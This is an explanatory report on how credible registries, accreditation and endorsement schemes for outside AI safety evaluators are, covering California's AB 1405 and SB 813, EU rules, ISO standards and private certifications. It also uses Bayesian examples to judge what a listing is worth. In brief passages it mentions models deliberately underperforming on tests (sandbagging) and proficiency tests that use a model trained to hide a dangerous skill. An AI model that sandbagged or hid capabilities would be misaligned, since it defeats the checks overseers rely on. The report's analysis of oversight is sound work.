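# How credible are accreditation and endorsement schemes for AI safety evaluations?

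## What do registries, accreditation and endorsement lists vouch for?

An AI safety evaluation is a test or structured investigation of what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Testers might ask a language model several hundred questions about dangerous viruses and have biologists mark the answers. They might give the model a computer and a set of hacking exercises, or spend two weeks looking for prompts that get past its refusals. AI developers run many of these tests themselves. An evaluator is a person or organisation outside the developer that does this work.

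There are few evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies, named METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular as examples of a small group of private specialists. METR and Apollo Research were non-profits when the paper came out. Companies such as Gray Swan and Haize Labs try to break safeguards. Governments also run tests, notably through the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and their pre-release tests have found problems that developers then fixed.

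An audit is wider than an evaluation, though it may include one. It assesses a developer's claims or practices against stated criteria and ends in a reported conclusion. METR's review of a report by the developer Anthropic, on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, was closer to an audit than to a test. METR reviewed the method and the evidence, and read an unredacted document so that it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. Writers do not agree on what "audit" means, so someone who calls himself an AI auditor could be offering to check only what a system produces, or also how people built it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" for the first and "assurance" for the second.

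### Why outsiders cannot judge the work

When a developer announces that an outside evaluator tested its new model and found no serious danger, readers can't judge what that finding is worth without knowing what access the evaluator had, how long it had, what methods it used, who paid, and whether the developer could veto publication. Usually they cannot find out. Brundage and colleagues, who surveyed practice up to December 2025, report that evaluators almost always work under confidential contracts negotiated separately with each developer. System cards, the documents that developers publish alongside a new model, often leave out the method, and some leave out the evaluator's name.

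The working conditions are poor as well. Most evaluators can only send inputs to a model and read what comes back. They rarely get more than a few weeks and often get days. Developers cap the number of queries, and sometimes change the model halfway through, which invalidates the earlier results. Participation is voluntary, so an evaluator that wants to see the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the company that owns it. (Several of the paper's authors work for evaluators and would gain from a bigger market for auditing. Its case for more auditing deserves some discount on that account. Its list of the field's weaknesses runs against their interest, and is easier to believe.)

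This does not show that any particular evaluation is bad, but good and bad evaluations look alike from outside. Careful and careless work can lead to the same reassuring paragraph in a system card, and careless work is probably cheaper and quicker. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that Lama Ahmad, who led red teaming (adversarial testing) at OpenAI, told a workshop in October 2024 that the field had no clear framework for which evaluators are trustworthy and in what areas. A scheme is an attempt to supply one. The term here covers any arrangement that registers, accredits, certifies or endorses evaluators, evaluations or evaluation tools.

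### One evaluator, four credentials

These credentials have similar names but offer very different assurances. To show the differences, this section uses an invented evaluator called Larkfield, a firm of eight people who test whether language models could help someone make a biological weapon.

Larkfield begins by registering. A registry is an official or private list of evaluators that meet its entry conditions, which may require only that they supply information. The firm sends in its address, the names of its directors and a description of its services. A clerk checks that the form is complete and adds Larkfield to the list. Customers can now find the firm and know whom to complain to, but nobody has examined any of its tests.

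Some months later, an industry group adds Larkfield's question set to an endorsement list. Such a list recommends tests, tools or evaluators, but the body that publishes it need not have tested them. The group's staff may have run the questions on ten models and compared the scores with expert judgement, or a committee member may have heard good things about them. The entry looks the same in both cases. It also covers the questions, not the people who use them, so another firm could use the same endorsed set badly.

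Larkfield's customers worry about leaks because some of its test questions would be useful to a weapon-maker, so the firm hires a certifier to examine its information security. Certification is a statement by an independent body that a product, process, person or organisation meets a standard. Larkfield passes and puts the certificate on its website. The certificate covers how the firm guards its files, but a visitor who sees "certified" next to "biosecurity testing" could easily think it covers the tests.

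Finally, Larkfield applies for accreditation, which is a formal finding by an authoritative body that an evaluator or certifier is competent and impartial for a stated scope. Assessors interview the staff, watch them run a test, go through old records and ask who owns the firm and who pays it. They accredit Larkfield for English-language question-and-answer tests of biological knowledge. If Larkfield then runs a trial in which volunteers attempt laboratory work with a model's help, it is still an accredited firm, but its accreditation doesn't cover that trial.

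The limit on scope comes from accreditation in other industries. Gaia-X's *Accreditation*, a glossary entry from a European data-infrastructure project, reproduces the international definition, which ties competence, impartiality and consistent operation to "specific conformity assessment activities". Impartiality also requires more than being outside the company. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the shared vocabulary of two international standards organisations, counts a consultant who works on a developer's behalf and under its control as a first party, just like the developer's own staff. A third party must be independent of the provider and have no interest as a user. A government institute might therefore not qualify, since ISO/IEC's examples of second parties, those with a user's interest, include regulators and state purchasers. Kim and colleagues define a third party more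 loosely, as anyone external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that definition would include an employee from another department.

Official titles are a poor guide to the kind of credential being offered. California's SB 813 provides for AI auditors to apply for "designation", which could be close to registration or to accreditation, depending on what officials check.

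### The chain of trust

Accreditation is long established and routine outside AI. For example, when a water company claims that the lead in its drinking water is within the legal limit, a laboratory tests samples to check this. A national accreditor has examined the laboratory's staff, instruments and records, and accreditors from other countries have examined the national accreditor. A household that knows nothing about chemistry can rely on the laboratory's figure because somebody competent has examined each step.

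Numbered international standards set out what each party has to satisfy:

| Standard | Whom it covers | Nearest counterpart in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | An evaluator that tests models for dangerous capabilities |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | A firm that certifies how a developer manages AI risk (ISO/IEC 42006 adds rules for this work) |
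| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | A body that would certify an AI product against a standard |
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | Whoever accredits the laboratories and certifiers |

A laboratory measures things, whereas a management-system certifier checks whether an organisation has suitable procedures and follows them, which it can do without measuring any product. A developer could therefore hold a management-system certificate even if nobody outside the company had tested its latest model.

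ISO/IEC 17011 (2017) sets requirements for the competence, consistent operation and impartiality of accreditors. The body that recognises accreditors is Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, a non-profit registered in New Zealand that took over from two older organisations on 1 January 2026, according to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations* (2026). It relies on peer evaluation, in which accreditors assess one another against ISO/IEC 17011. Those that pass accept one another's results, a principle that UKAS, the British accreditor, describes as "accredited once, accepted everywhere".

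In AI, the same chain would start with a developer's claim. An evaluator would test the claim, an accreditor would judge the evaluator, and another body would recognise the accreditor. Any one of these steps can fail even if the others are sound.

The claim may be too vague to check. An evaluator can test "our filter blocks 99% of the requests on this list" but not "our model is safe to release". Brundage and colleagues say that outside evaluators seldom confirm specific claims, partly because developers have made so few. Instead, they say, companies often set the threshold for unacceptable risk very high and describe the effect of their safeguards loosely. Even a precise claim may not apply to the current system if the developer has changed the model or the software around it since the test.

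An evaluator's finding can be wrong even when everyone is honest. The test questions may have leaked into the model's training data, which inflates its score. The testers may lack the skill to draw out what the model can do, or the model may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Less honestly, an evaluator may soften its conclusions to keep its access.

An accreditor can fail by checking an evaluator's paperwork without examining its work. It can also hold evaluators to an outdated standard, since standards bodies take years to revise their texts while AI capabilities change within months. NTIA, a US government agency that took public comments on AI accountability, warned that stringent or concentrated credentialing could artificially shrink the supply of evaluators. It also recognized that lower standards might increase the supply but make audits less effective.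 Some of its commenters doubted that formal independence rules help much, because the people who pay auditors can capture them regardless of the rules.

Accreditors gain recognition through evaluation by other accreditors. The argument for using these evaluators is that they know the trade, but they belong to the same agreement as the body they are judging, want their own certificates accepted abroad, and have little to gain from a quarrel. Mutual recognition is meant to remove the need for repeat assessment, so a country that joins accepts results from the weakest accreditor in the arrangement along with the best. These are reasons to expect problems, but they do not show how often problems occur.

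The upper half of this chain hardly exists for AI evaluators. Kim and colleagues describe standardised training and accreditation for AI auditors as nascent. Brundage and colleagues want the field to set up an accreditation programme and governments to create an "auditor of auditors" with power to revoke credentials. ISO/IEC note that an accreditation body may draw its authority from government, contracts, the scheme's owner or market acceptance. Even a complete chain may therefore rest only on enough people agreeing to accept the body at the top.

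### From the evaluator to the system

A listing is a place on a registry or endorsement list, or an accreditation. It may concern the evaluator's identity, its competence, the validity of its method, or the safety of the system it tested. People easily mistake one of these for another.

An evaluator's identity is the least that these schemes can vouch for, but confirming it is useful because some system cards do not name the evaluator. Accreditation is meant to vouch for competence, which does not guarantee a valid method because skilled people can still run the wrong test. Larkfield's staff may put 500 exam questions to a model without error, and it may still be unclear whether good answers show how much the model would help an attacker in a laboratory. Researchers use the term "construct validity" for whether a test measures what its users say it measures.

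Even if Larkfield is who it claims to be, its staff are excellent and its method is valid, that does not mean the model is safe. The most basic reason is that a good evaluator can find that a model is dangerous. ISO/IEC state that conformity assessment can have a negative outcome. Accreditation is a reason to believe Larkfield's report, whether it finds the model safe or dangerous.

A favourable report has limits too. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 10,000 attempts, and Larkfield makes 1,000 attempts. There is about a 90% chance (0.9999 to the power of 1,000) that Larkfield will see no dangerous answers and truthfully report that it found nothing. If the public then makes a million similar attempts, the model will give about 100 dangerous answers. In general, the worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower bound on the worst that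 a system can do. A well-drafted conclusion makes this limit clear. Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels, which are stated degrees of confidence in an audit. For the lowest, they suggest wording that begins "Within our three-week evaluation using API access, we found no evidence".

Much of what makes a system safe or unsafe also lies outside the test. Larkfield's biology result has no bearing on whether a thief could copy the model or on how the developer uses it internally before release. The result can also go out of date when the developer updates the model. Calling a system "safe" also requires deciding how much risk to accept, which no measurement can settle. ISO/IEC define conformity assessment as a demonstration that "specified requirements" are fulfilled, so someone must specify them first. In AI, Brundage and colleagues found that the criteria for passing or failing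 an evaluation are often implicit and that acceptable levels of risk differ between organisations.

Financial auditors have long faced a similar confusion. The public tends to think that a clean audit rules out fraud, but auditors promise less than that, and the profession calls the difference the expectations gap. The gap could be wider for AI listings, because readers have to draw a conclusion about the model from a statement about the evaluator.

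A listing is informative about an evaluator's quality only if good evaluators obtain it more often than bad ones, so a registry that admits everyone who completes the form is no evidence of quality. NTIA thought that openness about audit methods and goals might be the most important check on quality, with or without credentials. Putting a test on an approved list gives developers a reason to train for it and evaluators less reason to try others, so the endorsement itself may make the test worse. These schemes may also legitimise weak practice by letting a developer use a credential to suggest more safety than the work behind it supports, which critics call audit-washing. Supporters reply that the public can currently learn very little about evaluators, and that a scheme's owners can tighten a weak credential once it exists.

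## Which schemes exist, and what does each check before it lists anyone?

On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors. AB 1405 creates a public registry of them. SB 813 lets auditors apply to the state for a more selective designation, independent verification organization (IVO). According to a law-firm note on Mondaq, California is the first US state to regulate who may conduct AI audits. Both lists are still empty, because state officials have until 2027 to set them up.

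Europe and the private sector have their own schemes, which cover certifiers, companies, AI products or single evaluations. These schemes differ so much that being "listed" means little unless the reader knows what the listing covers, what was checked before it was granted, who paid, what the public can see, and how the holder can lose it.

### AB 1405: a registry of auditors

From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without first registering with California's Government Operations Agency. The enacted text defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs in order to comply with state law (reproduced in CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

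That definition leaves out much safety testing. Suppose a developer hires Larkfield, the invented biosecurity firm, to test whether a new model could help someone make a weapon. If the developer only wants to know the result, the work is probably not a covered audit and Larkfield need not register. If the developer wants Larkfield to confirm that it followed its own safety framework, the work probably is a covered audit, because a 2025 California law, SB 53, requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. Larkfield might ask the same model the same questions in both cases. The agency can write regulations that may draw the line more clearly, but under the enacted wording, an evaluator that only measures capabilities could stay off the registry indefinitely.

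An auditor that wants to register must send the agency:

- its business name
- its contact information
- a list of the California laws or regulations under which it conducts covered audits
- any relevant certifications or accreditations it holds
- a description of itself and its services, in no more than 500 words
- a standard operating procedure, which names the standards it applies and describes the basis for any claims it makes that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid

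The agency then issues a registration number and publishes what the auditor sent, with a prominent notice that registration is not a recommendation or endorsement by the state. Apart from the number and the notice, everything in the entry comes from the auditor, including any accreditations it lists, which the law does not require the agency to confirm with the accreditor. Nor does the law require an examination, an interview, a site visit or a review of past work. The agency could add such checks by regulation. Until it does, an AB 1405 registration is close to the plain registration that Larkfield obtained by filling in a form.

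The operating procedure is the most useful of the six items. Customers can compare two entries to see which auditor explains why its method works, and an auditor that names a standard it doesn't follow has put a false statement on a government website. However, auditors only have to explain "any claims" they make about validity, so an auditor that makes none has nothing to explain. Auditors may also redact trade secrets.

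Registration brings duties that are considerably stricter than the entry check. An auditor can't take on a covered audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable payment for the audit doesn't count. The auditor also can't audit a system or control it designed or operated for the client, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. The team must have the skills the job needs. This is the closest the law comes to a competence requirement, and the auditor itself decides whether its team meets it.

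One of these rules became weaker before the bill passed. Earlier versions barred an auditor from taking a job with a client within 12 months of completing the audit. The enacted rule stops individuals from seeking or accepting a job with the client only "while participating in the audit". An auditor could therefore sign a favourable report and apply to the client as soon as the audit ends. The general ban on conflicts might cover a deal made beforehand, but such a deal would be hard to prove.

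The law also requires the audit report to give the scope and objectives, the results with supporting documents, and suitable remedies for each deficiency. The report must describe whether the client followed its internal safety protocols, as far as these fall within the audit's scope. The auditor must also state the audit's limitations, including anything within scope that it did not assess and any material gaps in the evidence or access it had. For example, an auditor given four days and a rate-limited connection should disclose this in the report, whereas many system cards currently omit such details.

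However, AB 1405 requires the auditor to give this report only to the client. Nobody has to send it to the agency or publish it. A developer could quote the conclusion in a system card without publishing the page on limitations. The auditor has to keep its report and supporting documents for at least ten years, so an investigator could find the full version later.

The law provides for no routine inspections, so investigations begin with complaints. The agency must set up a web page where people can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and it "may investigate" the reports it receives. A violation is grounds for removing the auditor from the registry and referring it to the Attorney General, after written notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem. Few people are likely to complain. A client has no reason to object to a lenient audit, and the public never sees the audit report.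 Complaints are most likely to come from the auditor's own staff, and the law sensibly forbids auditors from silencing or punishing employees who come forward.

The agency must keep misconduct reports for as long as the auditor is registered and for ten years afterward, and must share them with other state agencies where enforcement requires it. It does not have to publish them, so an auditor with five complaints could have the same public entry as an auditor with none.

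Under AB 1405, licensed public accountants and their firms still have to register, but the law treats them as meeting its independence rules if they comply with their own profession's standards. A similar provision covers the report requirements. When the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. This spares accountants two sets of overlapping rules, and their profession has more experience with discipline than AI evaluation has. But AB 1405 relies on accountants' general duty of professional competence to ensure that they can tell a good capability test from a bad one.

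Every registered auditor must display its registration number clearly on all advertising for covered audits, which lets customers look the auditor up. But the law requires the no-endorsement notice only on the agency's website, so a potential client will see a state-issued number in the advertisement and won't see the notice unless they visit the site.

### SB 813: designation by the state

In the enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, designation is closer to accreditation than to registration, though with some pieces missing.

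An applicant must show its qualifications, address the agency's published criteria, and name the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methodologies it proposes to use. It must also provide any documents the agency needs to verify the application, so officials can at least check whether the applicant is telling the truth. AB 1405 has no equivalent document requirement.

The agency has yet to write the criteria. When it does, it must at least consider whether an IVO can assess the risks of an AI system "in operation" and identify suitable metrics, has people with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest, and is independent of the company it assesses. An IVO may take payment from that company at reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result.

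These criteria cover competence and impartiality, but SB 813 does not mention a scope for the designation. Larkfield knows about biological weapons but not hacking, yet it could receive the same designation as a firm of hackers. The agency could fix this by designating IVOs for particular risks, and it will probably at least consider doing so. The bill also does not specify whether assessors will watch applicants at work or only read their files, or how long a designation lasts. It is also unclear whether "in operation" covers a model that a developer has trained but not released, the stage at which a finding of danger would be most useful.

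The law's history explains some of these gaps. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) sets out the bill's successive versions, the first of which was much bolder. Under that version, the Attorney General would have designated private regulators for renewable three-year terms. These regulators would have certified AI models and withdrawn certificates from models that fell short, and courts would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care.

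By the summer of 2026, a standards commission had replaced the Attorney General in the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July, describes a seven-member commission: two business representatives, an academic, one member each for civil society and workers, the Attorney General, and the president of the accountancy board. The commission would have written a minimum compliance standard for AI systems and a more demanding "advanced safety standard". IVOs would have been auditors able to judge systems against the advanced standard, and the committee called them "effectively super-auditors".

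The enacted law leaves the Government Operations Agency to convene working groups that help identify standards, and it does not include a commission or a pair of standards. The groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. There is good reason to include the engineers, since they know how the systems work, but their employers are also the companies that IVOs will assess.

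The most important change is that the law no longer requires anyone to write a standard for the AI systems themselves. The agency must produce criteria for auditors, but each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. Unless the working groups settle on common ones, two IVOs could test the same model differently, reach different conclusions, and both be in good standing. The argument for this arrangement is that nobody yet knows which tests deserve to become official, and that a bad state standard would be worse than competing private ones. The bill's author seems to have wanted something like this, since the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the law as a "voluntary flexible framework".

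AB 1405 lets the agency charge auditors an annual fee that covers its reasonable costs. Earlier versions of SB 813 also provided for fees from applicants, but the enacted text does not. The agency therefore has fee income for the AB 1405 list, which involves almost no checking, but not for the SB 813 list, which requires officials to understand AI evaluation. Unless the legislature funds that work another way, the agency will be tempted to accept what applicants write without checking it.

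An IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after designation. It must summarise its standards and methods, describe changes in its governance or funding that bear on its independence, and update its application. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but must describe what it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. It need not report what it found, how many systems it examined, or how often it reached an unfavourable conclusion. One earlier version would have required IVOs to report on whether existing evaluation resources and safeguards were adequate for the risks, which would have given legislators some information about AI as well as about auditors. The law also doesn't expressly require the agency to publish a list of IVOs, though the designation seems unworkable without one.

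To avoid duplication, SB 813 requires the agency to accept, as far as practicable, existing reports, audits or assurance engagements prepared for "substantially similar requirements", provided they satisfy SB 813's own. It is unclear whose earlier audits the legislature had in mind. The clause applies to the part of the law about becoming and remaining an IVO, so it most naturally means that Larkfield could submit an existing assessment of itself. Mondaq reads it more broadly, as a saving for organisations that have already paid for AI audits under frameworks such as ISO/IEC 42001, and adds that the older work would not count automatically. On either reading, the clause's value depends on how strictly officials compare the old requirements with the new. If they are lax, they could accept a review of an organisation's paperwork as evidence that it is skilled at testing models.

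An IVO can lose its title under suspension and termination procedures that the agency must write. These must take account of failure to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, lapses in cybersecurity, and conduct that calls the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence into question. A wrong finding is not itself a ground, so if an IVO judged a model to be low-risk and the model then did serious damage, the agency would still have to show that the IVO had been careless, dishonest or incompetent. That seems fair, since a careful evaluator can be unlucky, but it means that somebody has to review the IVO's work.

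SB 813 does not require developers to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. Its practical attraction for developers is that a court may treat an audit as relevant evidence if someone sues them.

AB 1405 disclaims any endorsement of the auditor, whereas SB 813 disclaims endorsement of any AI system or model but not of the IVO. Disclaiming endorsement of the IVO would be hard to reconcile with the law's definition of one, which is an auditor that the agency has designated "as having demonstrated expertise". California will therefore be vouching for these organisations. The governor's executive order of 18 September, issued within days of the signing, goes further and refers to a framework for "certifying" IVOs, a word that the enacted law does not use.

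### Deadlines, and the November 2026 proposals

The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) also brings forward two of the agency's deadlines. The deadline for publishing the IVO application requirements, procedures and criteria moves from 1 January 2028, set by SB 813, to 1 May 2027. The deadline for opening the registry moves from 1 January 2029, set by AB 1405, to 1 December 2027. (Mondaq's note gives both May and December for the registry, but the order clearly sets December.) The ban on unregistered covered audits still starts on 1 January 2029. Registration will therefore be open but voluntary for 13 months, and customers may draw conclusions from which auditors register early.

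The order also required the agency to consult national experts and report by 16 November on whether stronger laws would be feasible. The agency had to consider placing IVOs inside the laboratories of large developers, having IVOs verify the safety frameworks and risk assessments that developers already file, and introducing a "kill switch" whose effectiveness an IVO would check.

The result was *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the governor released on 18 November. The agency wrote it in consultation with the state's emergency services office and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state set baseline standards for AI companies and require independent testing throughout training,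 development and deployment. It also recommends powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI systems that design their own successors.

The proposals would turn auditors' voluntary title into a licence. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* says the state would license IVOs and revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or technical expertise. The report also suggests that officials consider assigning auditors to developers. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying an Anadolu Agency account, adds that licensed IVOs would turn the state's standards into test procedures, assess models continuously, have sufficient access to them, and give regulators unredacted findings.

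These recommendations would fix several weaknesses in SB 813. IVOs would all use the same standard instead of each bringing their own, developers would have to submit to testing, and findings would reach someone other than the client. But an unsuitable standard, or a poor decision about whom to license, would affect every large developer, whereas a mistake under the present law affects only those that choose to take part.

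The recommendations need legislation to take effect, and CalMatters reported that legislators could introduce bills from 7 December. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. His promise did not include licences for auditors.

### The rest of the United States

California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in July that industry, federal policymakers and other states increasingly supported requirements for independent evaluation. Illinois has taken up the subject in SB 315, and the FRONTIER Act is before Congress. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and names no auditor or test, so the public has no list to consult and evaluators have nothing to apply for.

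The committee's analysis quotes a framework proposed by the developer Anthropic that differs sharply from California's laws on publication. Developers of advanced AI would have to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator with no financial interest in the developer. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the most capable models, and put questions to the company. It would then publish its own review, including whether the redactions were appropriate and whether it disagreed with any key claims. Apart from confidential material, it would generally be free to write what it liked. Anthropic would be subject to these rules, so it has an interest in proposing ones it finds acceptable. Even so, they would give the public far more to read than AB 1405, which doesn't require auditors to give their reports to anyone but the client.

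### The European Union

The EU checks assessors thoroughly for some kinds of AI and leaves the checking largely to developers for others. Under the EU's 2024 AI Act, national authorities approve assessors, called "notified bodies", to examine high-risk AI systems. The authority checks each applicant's independence, staff, procedures and cybersecurity, and the applicant can submit an accreditation certificate as part of its evidence. The European Commission numbers the approved bodies and publishes a list of them with the scope of each approval, meaning the tasks the body may perform. The national authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw an approval, and the Commission can investigate if it doubts a body's competence. This is much closer to full accreditation than anything California has enacted.

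Notified bodies have little to do with the systems that most people in AI safety worry about. They may examine biometric systems, and AI in products such as medical devices that already need outside assessment. For most of the other high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, the provider checks its own system. Notified bodies have no role in approving the general-purpose models behind chatbots and AI agents.

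Developers of the most capable of those models can choose to sign the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Those that sign agree to bring in independent external evaluators as well as running their own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned, technical skill and experience in model evaluation, and adequate information security, and they must agree to protect confidential information.

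The Code does not set up a body to check in advance who meets these conditions. The developer picks the evaluator and judges its qualifications, and the EU's AI Office can question the choice afterwards. A developer may go without an outside evaluator if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. Because so few evaluators exist, developers could use the second exception often. A public list of qualified firms would make it harder to invoke.

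### Standards and private schemes

Companies can get certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for how an organisation manages AI. The company hires a certifier, which checks its policies, risk assessments and records against the standard. If the company passes, the certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year, and the certifier can suspend or withdraw it for serious failures. The public can find out that the certificate exists and which part of the business it covers, but normally only the certifier and its client see the audit report.

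ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets out what certifiers' auditors need to know about AI and how long an audit should take. Accreditors can use it to decide whether a certifier is fit to issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The scheme therefore has a working chain of checks, which AI evaluators lack, but its certificates cover only how an organization manages AI.

AIUC-1 is closer to product testing. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also offers insurance, wrote it for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. An outside auditor reviews the vendor's safeguards, and testers try to make the agent misbehave. The vendor pays, and has to repeat the tests during the year to keep its certificate. Offering insurance gives the company a reason to care whether the certificates are accurate, because an insurer loses money when a certified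 agent causes a claim. It has less reason to care about harms that its policies don't cover, and a start-up can't insure against a catastrophe that kills thousands of people.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that evaluate AI, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions of independence, access and transparency for third-party evaluations. It addresses the complaint that readers can't tell what access an evaluator had or whether the developer controlled the result. AEF-1 covers only the terms of an evaluation, so meeting it does not show that the evaluator is competent.

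The table leaves out AEF-1, the White House accord and the American bills, which do not fit its columns.

| Scheme | What it covers | Check before entry | Who pays | What the public can see | How a holder loses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 (registry due December 2027) | Auditors that assess compliance with state law | Submission of information; no test of competence | Auditor pays the annual fee | The auditor's own information, a number and a no-endorsement notice | Removal for a violation, after notice and a chance to cure or contest |
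| California SB 813 (criteria due May 2027) | Auditors with expertise in AI risk | Qualifications, methods, staff and independence, under criteria still to come | No application fee in the law; the assessed company may pay the IVO | The criteria; the law does not expressly require a public list | Suspension or termination, under procedures still to come |
| California's November 2026 proposals (not law) | Licensed IVOs | Independence and technical expertise | AI companies, with a surcharge on audit fees to fund public computing | Undecided; regulators would get unredacted findings | Revocation of the licence |
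| EU AI Act notified bodies | Assessors of certain high-risk systems | National authority examines independence, competence and procedures | Usually the provider of the AI system | Commission's list, with the tasks each body may perform | Restriction, suspension or withdrawal |
| EU Code of Practice | No list; conditions for outside evaluators | Developer judges whether the evaluator qualifies | Not fixed by the Code | No register of evaluators | Nothing to lose |
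| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's AI management system | Certifier audits policies, processes and records | The organisation | The certificate and its scope | Suspension, withdrawal or expiry |
| AIUC-1 | AI agents | Review of safeguards and technical tests | The vendor | The standard and the vendor's certified status | Failure to renew or to keep up the tests |

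## How much should a listing change anyone's mind?

A listing and an evaluator's favourable report are both evidence. The strength of each depends on how much more often it appears when the claim behind it is true than when the claim is false.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes this exact. Suppose a developer claims that its new model can't help a novice make a biological weapon, and an evaluator tests the claim and passes it. P(true) is a reader's confidence in the claim beforehand, and P(false) is the remainder. P(pass | true) is the chance that the evaluator passes a claim that is true, and P(pass | false) is the chance that it passes one that is false. The reader's confidence afterwards should be:

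P(true | pass) = P(pass | true) × P(true) ÷ [P(pass | true) × P(true) + P(pass | false) × P(false)]

In words, this is the share of passed claims that are true. In an invented example, 800 of 1,000 safety claims are true, and evaluators pass 95% of the true ones, or 760. If they also pass 70% of the 200 false ones, or 140, then 760 of the 900 passed claims are true. A pass therefore raises the reader's confidence from 80% to about 84%, a small gain for several weeks of testing. If the evaluators pass only 10% of the false claims, or 20, a pass raises confidence to about 97%.

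The two groups of evaluators differ only in how they treat false claims. An evaluator that passes everything leaves the reader 80% confident in a claim, however good its laboratory or website.

### From the evaluator's listing to the developer's claim

Those figures are for an evaluator's verdict on a claim. A listing affects confidence in the claim only indirectly, by changing how likely it is that the evaluator is one of the strict ones.

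Suppose half of all evaluators are strict (they pass 10% of false claims), half are lax (they pass 70%), and a reader can't tell them apart. A pass from an unknown evaluator then raises the reader's confidence in a claim from 80% to about 90%. A registry that admits every evaluator adds nothing. If a scheme lists 90% of strict evaluators and 60% of lax ones, a pass from a listed evaluator raises confidence to about 92%. If it lists 90% of strict evaluators and only 10% of lax ones, confidence rises to about 96%. A demanding scheme is therefore useful, but even then most of the gain over 80% comes from the evaluation itself.

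Nobody knows the real rates for AI evaluators. To estimate them, someone has to find out which passed claims were false. One way is a back-check, in which a second team repeats part of the evaluator's work, as economists did with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Another is a proficiency test, in which the organiser gives evaluators a case whose answer it already knows, such as a model it has trained to hide a dangerous skill. Waiting for accidents would also reveal some false passes, but an accident involving biological weapons could kill many people.

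### Schemes that publish only their successes

In the invented example, the lax evaluators pass 900 claims in 1,000 and the strict ones pass 780. A reader who sees only a list of passes, without knowing how many developers applied, can't tell whether it came from the lax evaluators, the strict ones, or an evaluator that passes everyone. A scheme may be excellent, but it can't demonstrate this unless it publishes failures.

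Publishing failures would not be enough to show whether an evaluator is reliable. An evaluator that failed 22% of claims at random would have the same pass rate as the strict group, but its passes would provide no evidence about the claims. An evaluator can also have a low failure rate without being lax. Brundage and colleagues point out that AI auditors work closely with the companies they examine, and that those companies can fix problems before the results come out. A scheme could deal with this by publishing what auditors first found and what the developer then changed.

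Secrecy about failures also lets a developer keep trying evaluators until one passes its claim. If a developer with a false claim can approach three strict evaluators in turn and publish only a success, and the evaluators' errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes the claim is 27% (1 − 0.9³), compared with 10% for a single evaluator. A reader who knows that developers can do this should be about 94% confident in a claim that passed, instead of 97%.

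Certifiers in many fields keep rejections private. Academic journals, for example, don't publish lists of the papers they turned down. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) explains this with a mathematical model in which sellers prefer certifiers that conceal rejections, so a certifier that disclosed every rejection would lose their business. Because rejections stay hidden, sellers can try a demanding certifier first and move to an easier one if they fail.

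More surprisingly, they find that compulsory disclosure leaves buyers less informed. If the demanding certifiers have to reveal rejections, some sellers will skip them and go straight to the easy ones, so buyers never learn which of those products would have met the higher standard. Buyers may be better or worse off overall. The economists assume that certifiers make no mistakes and that buyers draw correct inferences, and they say the case for disclosure would be stronger if buyers were naive. Readers of AI system cards are probably closer to the naive kind, since they rarely know whom else the developer approached. Still, a rule on publishing failures would do more good if developers couldn't avoid it by choosing a more lenient evaluator.

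### Who wants the badge

In the example so far, true and false claims are equally likely to reach an evaluator. In a voluntary scheme they may not be, because a firm that customers distrust has a lot to gain from a badge, while a firm with an excellent reputation may not bother to get one.

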